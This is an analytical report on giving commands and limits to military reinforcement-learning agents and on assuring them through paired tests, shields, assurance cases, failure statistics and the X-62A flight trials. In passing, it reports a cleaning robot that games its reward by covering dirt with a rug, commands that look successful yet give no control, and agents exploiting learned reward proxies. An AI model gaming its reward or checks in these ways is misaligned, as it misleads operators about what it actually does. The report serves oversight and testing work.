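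### The case nobody foresaw

A serious objection to giving authority in advance is that the most important case may be one nobody thought of. Devitt's own example of the battle of Goose Green, in the Falklands War, supports this, because a detailed plan in phases nearly led to disaster for the British there. A longer directive might only repeat that mistake in software.

Narrower and shorter grants reduce the exposure. Suppose that situations the grant handles badly arise at random, on average once in 50 hours of operation. The chance of meeting at least one during a grant of t hours is:

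P = 1 − e^(−t/50)

| Length of grant | Chance of at least one such situation |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 38% |
| 4 hours | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 1% |

If a commander renews a half-hour grant 47 times without looking at anything new, the risk over the day is still 38 per cent. Renewal helps only if someone reassesses the situation and can change the terms. At five minutes each, 48 such reviews would take four hours of an officer's day, so the shortest practical grant depends on the staff available.

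Time and area limits have an advantage over lists of triggers because they don't depend on predicting what will go wrong. An agent whose authority ends at 16:00 loses it then, whether the problem is a new kind of drone or a ceasefire missing from its data. For some tasks, though, these limits can't be made very narrow. A missile defense system has to cover everything under threat, and a commander who switches it on only when an attack seems likely may be too late.

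A narrow grant of authority can also cause harm by forbidding helpful actions. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel on patrol passing a stranded boat that carries citizens of the vessel's own country. Helping them would reveal the vessel's position. If the directive allows only the patrol route, the vessel will sail on, and people may not learn that it did so until the patrol is over.

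## Giving operators commands and limits that change the agent's behaviour

The convoy commander's grant of authority has no effect until engineers connect it to the agent's behaviour. They can do this in four ways: make the command part of the agent's input, train the agent to keep a measure of unwanted outcomes below a limit, check each action while the agent runs, or let people correct the agent.

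### Commands as part of the input

A command-conditioned agent, such as the German ReLeGSim agent with selectable priorities, has a policy π(a | s, g) that takes both the state s and a command g as input. Möbius and colleagues point out that developers cannot add this ability later without changing the agent, so a headquarters has to decide before training begins which commands it wants.

*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the Dutch Faculty of Military Sciences and Tilburg University, tested whether such commands work. It used MicroRTS, a small game in which players gather resources, build barracks and fight. The agent always has four commands at once, one each for its economy, the types of military unit it builds,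 the posture of its army and the use of its workers. The 16 available commands combine in 192 ways.

Each command has a success criterion that a program can check. HEAVY succeeds if the agent produces at least three new military units and at least 75 per cent of them are heavy. OFFENSE succeeds if the army is in an offensive position for at least half the time measured. HARASS succeeds if a worker stays in the opponent's half of the map for 40 checks in a row.

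The researchers wanted every command to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time. They gave each one a weight λ, which determines how much carrying out that command counts in training compared with playing the game well. After each batch of experience, the program adjusts the weight:

λ_new = λ_old + 0.01 × (0.8 − success rate)

If a command succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, its weight rises by 0.002. The success rate is a running average, and the weight stays between 0.05 and 1. After 240 million training steps, all 16 commands had success rates between 75 and 100 per cent, at or near their targets.

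### The paired test

The researchers then froze the agent and tested five of the commands in a different way. Every game began with the same commands. Once the agent had a base, a barracks, at least four workers and a military unit, they gave it either a reference set of commands or a set that differed by one command. The agent played 134 games against three opponents, and the researchers compared what happened after that point in games that started from the same random seed.

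| Command | Success rate in training | What the researchers measured | With the reference command | With the tested command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | 82% | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| HEAVY | 75% | Heavy units as a share of new military units | 0% | 100% |
| RANGED | 80% | Ranged units as a share of new military units | 0% | 100% |
| OFFENSE | 79% | Army's position, from its own base (0) to the enemy's (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
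| HARASS | 79% | Share of workers in the enemy's half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The HEAVY command completely determined what the agent built, even though it had the lowest training success rate of all 16 commands. OFFENSE and HARASS had slightly higher success rates but no measurable effect. The program judges a command over periods called windows, and in these games the agent met the HARASS criterion in 15 of 22 windows. But it sent no more workers forward than when it was told to keep them on economic work.

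A success rate measures how often something happens after a command, including the times it would have happened anyway. In an invented example, a tester orders a company to advance in 100 simulated situations, and it advances in 80. If it would have advanced in 78 of those situations under an order to hold, the order to advance has almost no effect. If it would have advanced in only five, the order works well. The success rate is 80 per cent in both cases. The paired test measures the difference directly:

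effect = average of [m(s, tested command) − m(s, reference command)]

Here m is a physical result, such as how far the army moved, and s is the state in which the tester issues both commands.

The two commands have to be tested from the same state because the agent can receive OFFENSE only when it has an army, and by then the criterion is often easy to meet. In positions the researchers constructed with six units, the agent met the criterion all eight times, but it advanced just as far under every other posture command. Soon after the opening, against an opponent called coacAI, it met the criterion in none of eight games.

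Training made the problem harder to detect. During training, a separate program, the strategist, chose many of the commands according to which ones won games. OFFENSE changed nothing, so it had no advantage over the default, and the strategist rarely chose it. In the last tenth of training, OFFENSE appeared in only 3 per cent of plans against coacAI, which left few results for adjusting its weight.

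The agent's record did not reveal this problem either. With the strategist choosing its commands, the agent won 97 of 100 games against one trained without commands. In 1,200 games against other opponents, the strategist never changed the army's posture from DEFENSE, so the agent's wins in those games did not depend on an ability to attack on command.

The evidence comes from one trained agent in a simple game. Only the paired games against coacAI matched exactly until the command changed, because the other two opponents behaved randomly from the start. Even so, the statistical intervals for OFFENSE and HARASS rule out effects larger than 0.07 on scales from 0 to 1. The study shows that a command can pass its training criterion without giving the operator any control, but not how often this happens in larger systems.

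An operator with real control over the agent can make it lose by giving a bad command. Ordering HEAVY instead of the reference choice, LIGHT, turned eight wins in eight games against coacAI into eight losses. A command with no effect is also dangerous, because an officer may tell the neighbouring battalion to expect an advance that never comes.

A result of zero can also mean that the agent already does what the command asks. If an agent defends by default, an operator who orders it to defend will see it do so, and will discover the problem only after ordering an attack. Testers should therefore compare commands that ask for opposite things. In a simulator, they can test each command from the same saved position. In a field exercise, they would have to assign the commands at random across many similar situations, which takes far more trials.

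### Limits on average cost

Constrained RL separates what the agent should achieve from what it should avoid. The designer defines a cost cₜ for each step, such as the number of shells that land in a protected village. Training then looks for the policy that will:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over many rollouts, and d is the limit. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ while the average cost exceeds d. The designer then has to decide how much harm is acceptable, rather than how many points to deduct for a shell landing in the village compared with a lost tank.

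The limit applies to an average, so it can permit a rare disaster. Suppose the limit, d, is 0.1 shells per battle and two policies meet it.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 1 shell hits the village in 1 battle out of 10 | 100 shells hit the village in 1 battle out of 1,000 |
| Average shells per battle | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average in the worst 1% of battles | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of seeing any breach in 50 test battles | 99.5% | 4.9% |

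If shelling the village occasionally wins a battle that would otherwise be lost, training will select policy B. Testers who run 50 battles will probably see nothing wrong with it.

The designer could address this by limiting the average cost in the worst 1 per cent of battles, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Limiting the probability of any breach would not solve the problem, because B breaches the rule far less often than A. Estimating conditional value at risk takes many rollouts, since B would produce only about ten breaches in 10,000 battles.

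Some versions of constrained RL also discount costs as they do rewards. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 100 shells that hit the village at step 500 would add only about 0.7 to the total cost. There is no good reason to give harm to civilians less weight because it happens later.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) demonstrates a simpler method related to this one. A robot on a grid of 25 squares has to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, one at a time. A cheap sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, so the robot also earns reward by covering dirt with a rug. When Osei trained the robot on the sensor's reward alone, it covered two pieces and delivered none.

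Osei then added a penalty of 2 for each piece covered, and for a piece still in the robot's possession when the run ended. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Every piece that raises the sensor's count must end up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's possession. In this small world, therefore:

sensor gain = pieces delivered + penalised events

If software allowed at most K penalised events in a run, the number of pieces delivered could never fall more than K below the sensor gain. This would hold in every run, not just on average. A fixed penalty provides no such guarantee because it only discourages these events. Osei trained the robot with the penalty and did not test the hard cap.

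Osei describes the final policy as free of both covering and abandonment. But the robot must have ended the run still carrying a piece, because the reported figures are a sensor gain of three, two deliveries and one penalised event, with nothing covered.

The discount factor of 0.95 may have contributed to this. Picking up a piece earns a reward of 1 immediately, while a penalty of 2 that comes 14 steps later is discounted to 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98. An early pickup can therefore yield a net gain even if the robot never delivers the piece. This explanation is an inference from the settings. The experiment used a single layout, so it cannot show how the method would perform on others.

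### Checks on each action

Penalties also failed in a military simulation. In *Advancing Military Decision Support*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025) wanted ReLeGSim agents to carry out an operation plan so that staff could watch them and look for weaknesses in the plan. Rewarding the agents for following the plan did not work, so the researchers turned to action masking, which removes forbidden choices before the agent selects one.

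The agent first picks a company, then a type of order, and then details such as the destination. At each stage, the mask removes the options that do not fit the plan. Masking enforced the plan better than rewards had. The researchers also dropped the written orders they had introduced in 2022, partly because masks were hard to apply to sentences.

A shield is a separate program that sits between the policy and the force. It checks each action the policy proposes and lets it through or replaces it:

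executed action = a if the check approves a, otherwise b(s)

Here b is a backup controller, a simpler program that might brake, hold position or drive to the last stopping place under cover. A shield can work even if nobody understands how the policy chooses actions, because the shield checks only the proposed action and its likely consequences.

A shield that keeps an escort vehicle out of a village has to act before the vehicle reaches the village's edge. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop. A half-second software delay adds 10 metres, and a possible navigation error of 30 metres brings the required margin to 90 metres. On ice, where the brakes might manage only 2 metres per second squared, the margin would have to be 140 metres, and a shield that still used 90 could not guarantee that the vehicle would stop in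 time.

Correct sensing matters just as much. If an enemy feeds the vehicle a false satellite signal that shifts its apparent position by 300 metres, the shield may approve a route through the village and record no breach. A second source of position data, such as landmarks in the camera image, would help if the same attack did not affect both sources.

Engineers also need a rule that a program can apply. A program can check "Stay inside this area" using only the vehicle's coordinates and a boundary on a map, but no sensor measures the civilian harm and military advantage that a proportionality judgement has to weigh. Engineers could write a cruder rule, such as no artillery within 500 metres of a listed hospital, but that would miss a clinic that opened yesterday. A shot can be disproportionate even if it satisfies the rule, so a person still has to judge it.

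Even simple rules can conflict. Suppose the escorts must stay within 1 km of the road and at least 200 metres from civilians, and a crowd spreads across the whole corridor. Every move may then break one rule or the other. The commander has to rank the rules in advance, and the backup controller needs a safe action for such cases.

Blocking actions can also exclude good ones. Möbius and colleagues acknowledge that masking may prevent an agent from briefly leaving its path to avoid a threat. An agent trained behind a mask also never learns what happens when it makes a forbidden move, so if the mask fails in service, nothing in its training discourages such moves. If a shield is added only after training, the backup controller can take the force into situations the agent has never met. Developers should therefore test how the agent behaves both when the shield works and when it fails.

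### Corrections and preferences

The Army Research Laboratory's proposed programme of interactive machine learning would have people guide agents during training and in use. Madison and colleagues describe how people could give instructions, demonstrate the desired behaviour, correct an action the agent is about to take, and rate or compare results. Staff could use these inputs to stop risky behaviour, announce a change of mission or prohibit an action.

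Comparisons are useful when officers can recognise a good plan but cannot write a formula for it. An officer watches two rollouts, A and B, and chooses the better one. The program then fits a learned reward R̂ to many such choices, commonly with this formula:

P(officer prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R̂(A) − R̂(B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that the officer will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. The agent then trains on R̂, which could supply the reward for expert-approved behaviour that the TigerClaw simulator could not measure.

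The learned reward is still only a proxy, and the agent can exploit its errors. The reward also reflects only what the officers saw. If the replay does not display fuel, their choices contain little information about fuel, and the agent may learn to arrive with no fuel left.

Officers may also disagree. Suppose one always prefers a fast, costly attack and another always prefers a slow, careful one, and each makes 100 comparisons. If the program pools their choices, it will give both attacks the same score, even though each officer has a preference. Madison and colleagues note that most existing methods either learn from one person or treat several people's feedback as if it came from one. The open problems they list include conflicting feedback, staff who are only sometimes available, and important information from a minority of users.

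A single correction can also be ambiguous. When an operator moves a planned route away from a bridge, the agent could learn to avoid that bridge, to avoid all bridges or to prefer northern routes. The system might ask the operator which was meant, but this takes time. It could also apply the correction to the current plan without learning from it, which leaves the tested policy unchanged.

Human input can also lose its influence. Osei added demonstrations of honest delivery to the robot's training. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote them, and the robot's performance fell back towards its level before the penalty. The final version stored the demonstrations separately and drew half of each training batch from them.

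Madison and colleagues set out a research agenda and report no experiments of their own. In 2024, they expected smaller applications within five years and more advanced systems by 2040. They want methods that work when communications are poor, which is when an operator's corrections are least likely to arrive.

### What each method guarantees

Only a runtime constraint can promise something about every single action, and that promise depends on its sensors and its model of the world.

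| Method | What it can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Command as an input | Nothing by itself; a paired test estimates the command's average effect | The situation in use resembles those in the test |
| Limit on average cost | An average cost at or below d, if training succeeds | Conditions like those in training; no promise about any one battle |
| Shield or mask | No action that breaks the written rule goes ahead | Correct sensing, a correct model and a working backup |
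| Human feedback | No fixed limit; it makes behaviour that people preferred more likely | Representative feedback and a learned reward that the agent does not exploit |

The convoy's terms need different methods. The village boundary belongs in a shield, because one breach could kill people and engineers can draw the rule on a map. A limit on average fuel consumption would be suitable, because going slightly over in one run does little harm. A command could put the crews' lives ahead of the cargo, if a paired test showed that the escorts protect the trucks differently when the operator reverses that priority. Feedback could help with matters such as how closely an escort should follow a truck, which drivers can judge more easily than engineers can define.

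These methods also require the operator to know different things. According to *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025), an operator who gives a system precise instructions beforehand has to anticipate the conditions it will meet, and one who gives it only a goal also has to understand how it turns goals into actions. Commands such as OFFENSE are closer to goals, so the operator would need to know that this agent advances just as far without a command.

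### Taking over from the agent

Sometimes the operator has to override the agent and direct the force personally. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a surveillance drone that flies low on its own. When the operator notices civilians below, the operator takes over and decides whether a thorough search matters more than the civilians' privacy. This fails if the operator is not watching. In another version, the drone detects that the situation may be morally sensitive and leaves the decision to the operator, which fails if the drone does not detect the civilians.

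Operators need to see what the system is doing before they can take over. In a trial by the same researchers, eight soldiers worked with a dog-shaped robot in virtual reality, walking through the mission on a treadmill. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Some said that control should not mean approving many of its actions, because that would increase their workload. The trial was small and measured how much control the soldiers felt they had, not how well they could stop the robot.

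Operators also need time to take over. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to notice an alert, 60 to understand the situation, 30 to decide and 10 to send an order. In those two minutes, a company moving at 30 km/h travels 1 km. If the company is 90 seconds from a minefield when the alert comes, the operator can't stop it in time. The system has to give the alert at least two minutes before the last point at which the company can still stop, and testers should measure how long operators take to respond when they are busy with something else.

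An override can be dangerous, depending on where the forces are when it is given. Suppose an agent is sending three companies across a river. One has reached the far bank, one is in the ford and one is waiting to cross. An order to halt would leave the first without support and the second stationary in the water. Even if the operator is right to reject the agent's plan, they may still have to finish the crossing.

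A useful handover display would therefore show more than a map of current positions:

- what each unit is doing and which of its orders are still waiting to be carried out;
- anything nobody can recall, such as artillery shells already in flight;
- the next step that cannot be undone, and the time left before it;
- what the agent will do if the operator does nothing.

An operator also cannot take over every small decision. Giving one order to each of TigerClaw's 13 units, at ten seconds an order, would take more than two minutes, and the first units might need new orders by then. The operator needs a few broad commands, such as "finish crossing and defend", that software can turn into movements. If the trained agent does this, the override works only when the agent responds to the command. Testers should check this with the paired test, issuing the override in one copy of the battle and letting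 the other continue without it. If the operator suspects that the agent is at fault, a separate backup controller should carry out the command.

By the time the operator returns control to the agent, the operator's orders may have left the companies in positions that the agent never encountered in training, with less ammunition and a different objective. Before this second handover, the staff could run the agent in the simulator from the current position to see what it would do first. If there is no time for that, the operator can keep control until the companies reach a planned halt from which the staff have already tested the agent.

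## Assuring a trained agent: claims, evidence and expiry

Before a headquarters gives an agent control of a force, or restores that control after an override, somebody has to decide whether the agent's test results justify doing so. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision in a form other people can check. It consists of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence for or against those claims, and an argument connecting the two. Engineers often use the related term safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) ties to "a given application in a given operating environment".

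People tend to neglect the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Suppose an agent wins 100 simulated battles on one map, and its supplier claims that it can plan attacks. The wins support this claim only if someone can explain why results on that map should carry over to others. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument create an appearance of assurance while nobody examines the inference.

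### A short case for a river-crossing planner

In a hypothetical case, a frozen RL agent plans river crossings for a battalion. The operator can order it to seize the far bank and then either move on or hold the bank for a given number of hours. The operator can also mark places to avoid and set a limit on losses. The main claim is that, within its mission envelope, version 3 of the agent produces plans that stay within the operator's stated intent at least 99 times in 100.

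A mission envelope is the stated set of tasks, places, forces and conditions for which people have tested and approved a system. Here it covers crossings between two named bridges, with up to 13 units on each side, water below a set depth, and reports on the enemy less than ten minutes old.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's orders change the plan | Paired tests of both orders from the same starting positions | Real orders and positions resemble those in the tests |
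| Plans meet the stated terms at least 99 times in 100 | 299 rollouts without a violation, in scenarios that a separate team drew at random from the envelope | The simulator is right about the river, the enemy and the weapons |
| No unit enters a marked place | A runtime constraint, tested with false position data as well as good data | The map shows the places correctly |
| The staff use the agent only inside the envelope | Automatic checks on depth, force size and the age of reports | An officer notices changes that no sensor measures |
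| The version in use is the one tested | A digital fingerprint of the software | The systems that supply its inputs have not changed |

The argument depends most on the assumption that the simulator is accurate, and the 299 rollouts do not support that assumption because they all use the same simulator. Engineers could test it by driving real vehicles through the ford and comparing their crossing times with the simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicts 12 minutes and the vehicles need 30, the mismatch shows why the second supporting claim fails.

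The word "stated" also limits the main claim. A plan can satisfy every term the operator entered and still cut off a village's only water supply if nobody thought to mention that supply. The case should name the person who accepts this remaining risk.

### What testers usually assume

To find out what military testing assumes about the system under test, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They inferred eight assumptions, in four clusters, from these practices. They also interviewed a dozen experts, chosen through personal contacts.

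The study by Richard and colleagues covers agents built on language models, which choose their own sources, retain memories and delegate work. It excludes classical machine learning and includes no tests of its own. The entries for RL policies below are therefore inferences from how such policies work.

| Cluster | Assumption | Frozen RL policy | RL policy that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each | Fails for long sequences of actions | Fails |
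| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs beforehand | Mostly holds, because the format is fixed | Mostly holds |
| Specifiability | Connections to other systems stay the same | Holds until engineers change them | Holds until engineers change them |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Holds in a simulator if every run starts afresh | Fails across updates |
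| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Fails if the enemy or the terrain changes | Fails even if they do not |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Holds, though the learned goal may be wrong | Can fail |
| Composability | Parts tested separately remain a guide to the whole | Can fail | Can fail |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can intervene in time | Can fail | Can fail, and old experience may mislead |

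Freezing a policy therefore deals with two of the problems, unstable trials and a changing objective, but it does not help testers divide behaviour into classes. Richard and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a system that proposes two unit reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, while the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who puts both in the class "unit reassignment" and samples one may check only the harmless move. An RL planner with 14 actions for each unit presents the same difficulty, because the danger lies in the timing and combination of actions.

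Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such systems behave, but that testers may be able to support narrower ones as methods mature. They propose ten:

- **Specifiability:** people trust the agent only for a delimited role; testers can recognise a bad plan even when its final result looks acceptable; and software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they go ahead.
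- **Stability:** testers can separate a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation; they can trace it to a cause; and authorised corrections reach every part of the system in time.
- **Composability:** testers establish confidence again for the assembled system; they can observe what its agents pass to each other; they can trace failures to their origin; and they can detect behaviour that appears only in combination.

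Richard and colleagues did not assess supervisability, so their study contains no claims for it. They left it for later work that draws on human-factors research. This is a serious gap for anyone relying on an operator, and the operator tests described below would help fill it.

The composability claims need their own evidence. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two language models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them. These figures do not transfer to RL agents, but well-tested RL agents can also fail in combination. For example, two company agents can block each other at a crossing.

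### How many clean runs are enough

If an agent fails in a proportion p of rollouts, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Rollouts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

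If testers see one failure, they need about 4,700 rollouts in total to support the same bound of 1 in 1,000. Even an agent that fails at half the permitted rate, once in 2,000 rollouts on average, has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

Simulation can usually provide enough runs. At the pace of TigerClaw's OpSim training, 3,000 battles take less than 40 minutes, while a battalion practising one real crossing a day would need more than eight years to complete 3,000.

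The bounds hold only for the conditions sampled. Suppose the testers ran 100 of the 3,000 rollouts on each of 30 maps, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on the map. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound for a new map of the same kind is 9.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The rollouts provide no bound for a kind of terrain that none of the maps contains.

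Using test results to choose among candidate agents also weakens those results as evidence. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents that each fail 3 per cent of the time and tests each one 100 times. There is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will show no failures. If the developer submits that agent, its test record will make it look more reliable than it is. A separate team should test the chosen agent again on scenarios that played no part in choosing it.

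### AMLAS-RL and a vehicle that passed its random tests

A method called AMLAS-RL builds this separation into development. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it from AMLAS, which provides guidance for programs trained on labelled examples. It has six stages:

1. Define the system, its surroundings and its safety requirements.
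2. Turn these into requirements for the RL agent.
3. Plan the training, the developers' tests and an independent verification.
4. Write the reward function, then train and test the agent.
5. Have the verification team test it.
6. Test it as part of the whole system and log its errors.

Each stage adds evidence and part of the argument. When the agent fails, the developers return to an earlier stage.

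The third stage differs most from the original method because an RL agent has no fixed set of training examples to inspect. The team instead examines the simulator that generates the agent's experience. They check whether its inputs match those in use, whether it reproduces real dynamics, and whether training covers the operating conditions in suitable proportions. The developers do not see the verification plan, so they cannot tune the agent to pass it.

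Imrie and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in unsafe zones. The verification team ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 from positions close to the obstacle.

| | Required | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' random trials | Verifiers' trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
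| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials but failed two of them near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the planning stage. The verifiers also built a simplified mathematical model from 5,000 further trials. Its results met the requirements, so it did not reveal the weakness either.

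The passes are weaker evidence that the vehicle meets its requirements than they appear. With 304 successes in 500 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 65 per cent, so the vehicle may not meet the 60 per cent requirement even in ordinary positions. The difference between 60.8 and 57.6 per cent could also be due to chance. The limit on steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the published figure is an average. If a quarter of missions spent 50 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent four, the average would be 15.5, even though a quarter of missions exceeded the limit.

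The example also assumes that the simulator reproduces the vehicle perfectly. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot, which would test that assumption.

### Searching for failures, attacking the agent and watching it in service

Starting the vehicle near the obstacle is a simple form of scenario search, in which testers look for the conditions most likely to cause failure. Someone who knows the task can choose these conditions by hand. A program can also search for them by measuring how close each rollout came to breaking a requirement, changing the scenario slightly, and keeping the changes that brought it closer. For the river planner, the program could vary the rain, the enemy's position and the age of reports until the planner produced a plan that lost the bank.

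Search finds failures faster than random sampling, but the proportion of failures it finds is not the rate to expect in use. Testers have to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of operations in condition i × failure rate in condition i)

Suppose the agent fails 30 of 500 rollouts in heavy rain and none of 500 in dry weather. If it rains heavily in 2 per cent of operations, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.02 × 6 per cent, or 0.12 per cent. But 500 dry runs without a failure are still consistent with a dry-weather failure rate of 0.6 per cent, so the true overall rate could be about 0.7 per cent. During a week of heavy rain, the commander faces a rate of about 6 per cent. Excluding heavy rain from the operating envelope would be more useful than quoting the average.

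Adversarial testing uses an opponent trained to make the agent fail, rather than relying on chance to expose failures. The attacks on KataGo showed why testers should report the attacker's resources as well as the result. A claim that nobody has beaten the agent is weak if nobody tried hard. Another team can check and try to overturn a more specific claim, such as "an attacker with the frozen policy and a tenth of its training budget caused violations in fewer than 1 per cent of battles". Even then, a failed attack does not prove that a better one is impossible.

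After deployment, monitoring can show when the assumptions behind the tests no longer hold. Signs include inputs outside the envelope, crossings that take longer than the simulator predicted, and a rise in blocked actions. Suppose the tests led the staff to expect a runtime constraint to block an average of two actions per 100 hours, but it blocks seven in 100 hours. If blocks occur independently and nothing has changed, the chance of seven or more is less than 0.5 per cent, so somebody should investigate.

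Richard and colleagues find that current monitoring practice is more mature for data than for an agent's behaviour. One method they describe is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically run recent inputs through both versions. For an RL policy that keeps learning, engineers could measure the average difference in action probabilities:

difference = average over states of ½ Σ |π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)|

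Zero means the policies behave identically in those states, and 1 means they never choose the same action. A small average does not prove that a policy is safe, because the policy can behave as before in 999 states and send a company into a minefield in the thousandth.

### Staged tests in the X-62A

Staged testing makes conditions more realistic step by step while people can still stop the agent. DARPA, the U.S. military's advanced research agency, used it for AI agents that fly fighter aircraft. Its Air Combat Evolution programme began in 2019, and in August 2020 an agent defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four teams then flew their agents on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in December 2022. In those flights, the opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was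 aboard to take over if anything went wrong.

By September 2023 an agent was flying an F-16 against a human pilot in another. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during these dogfights. The Air Force's account refers only to machine learning, but Shield AI, one of the contractors, states in *Autonomy for the World* that its work involved extensive RL training.

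*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out similar precautions for flight-testing a neural-network controller. The team would simulate every scenario before flying it, fly only in good visibility, stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude, and rely on a human safety pilot as the final safeguard. Each precaution narrows what must be true of the controller before the next test can go ahead.

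Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, also reported differences between the results in simulation and those in real flight. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) quotes Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force's test pilot school, as saying that some of the agents' behaviour was not what the team expected. He defined trust as whether an agent achieves the aims of the engagement while complying with established flying norms. Testers can check whether an agent meets that definition, which makes it more useful in an assurance case than a pilot's general confidence. Officials did not disclose who won the dogfights.

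The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. If a single agent had flown all 21 without failure, the upper bound on its failure rate per flight would still be about 13 per cent. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, and it could switch between versions of an agent in the air. This is a fast way to improve an agent, but the flights did not build up a record for any one version.

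The tests left out much of combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries among the missing elements. Tests in April 2026 added real-world sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent using infrared sensor data made 27 intercepts of a live aircraft in eight flights. Work that month also included safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes an earlier trial on the X-62A in which human pilots deliberately tried to break the aircraft's runtime limits.

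In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified standard F-16, with a pilot aboard who could switch back to human control. DARPA plans tests with several agents next.

The X-62A flights are a good model for how to stage tests, but they provide no evidence that an RL planner is ready for a headquarters. A dogfighting agent controls one aircraft, and a safety pilot can see and feel a mistake within seconds. If a planning agent leaves the infantry behind, the mistake may become clear only when the enemy counter-attacks 12 hours later, and switching the agent off will not undo it.

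A planner could go through similar stages. It would first work in simulation, then draft plans alongside a staff that does not use them, and then direct simulated forces in a command-post exercise. After that, it could plan for real units on a training ground. Each stage needs a pass mark set beforehand and a person who can stop the exercise.

### Testing whether operators know what the agent will do

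None of these tests measures the gap between what operators expect and what the agent does. DARPA's programme came close, fitting training jets with sensors to record pilots' physical responses for clues about whether they trusted the AI. But a relaxed pilot may still be wrong about its next turn. A direct test, proposed here and not an established military method, would make operators commit to a prediction before they see the agent's action:

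1. A separate team draws situations from the mission envelope, including some near its limits.
2. The operator sees only what the real display would show, and writes down what the agent will do next, how sure they are, and what they would tell neighbouring units to do.
3. The team reveals the agent's action and runs the simulation forward with the operator's instructions in effect.
4. The team scores each wrong prediction by the harm it would have caused.

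The operator's instructions matter because a wrong prediction does harm mainly through the actions people base on it. Suppose the operator expects a tank company to stop short of a wood and clears the artillery to fire into the wood. If the company enters it, the company comes under friendly fire. By contrast, wrongly predicting which side of a farmhouse the company will pass may not matter.

The following results are invented. The penalty is 1 point for a harmless error, 5 for an error that causes a serious delay, and 25 for an error that puts friendly troops or civilians under fire.

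| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Harmless errors | 0 | 10 |
| Errors causing serious delay | 2 | 0 |
| Errors putting people under fire | 2 | 0 |
| Total penalty | 60 | 10 |

The first operator predicts more actions correctly but is more dangerous to work with. The second made no serious errors in 40 situations, but that is too few to show that such errors are rare, because the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. The team should also compare both operators' scores with that of a simple rule, such as predicting that every unit will continue what it is doing. If the rule scores as well as the operators, the operators have learned little about the agent.

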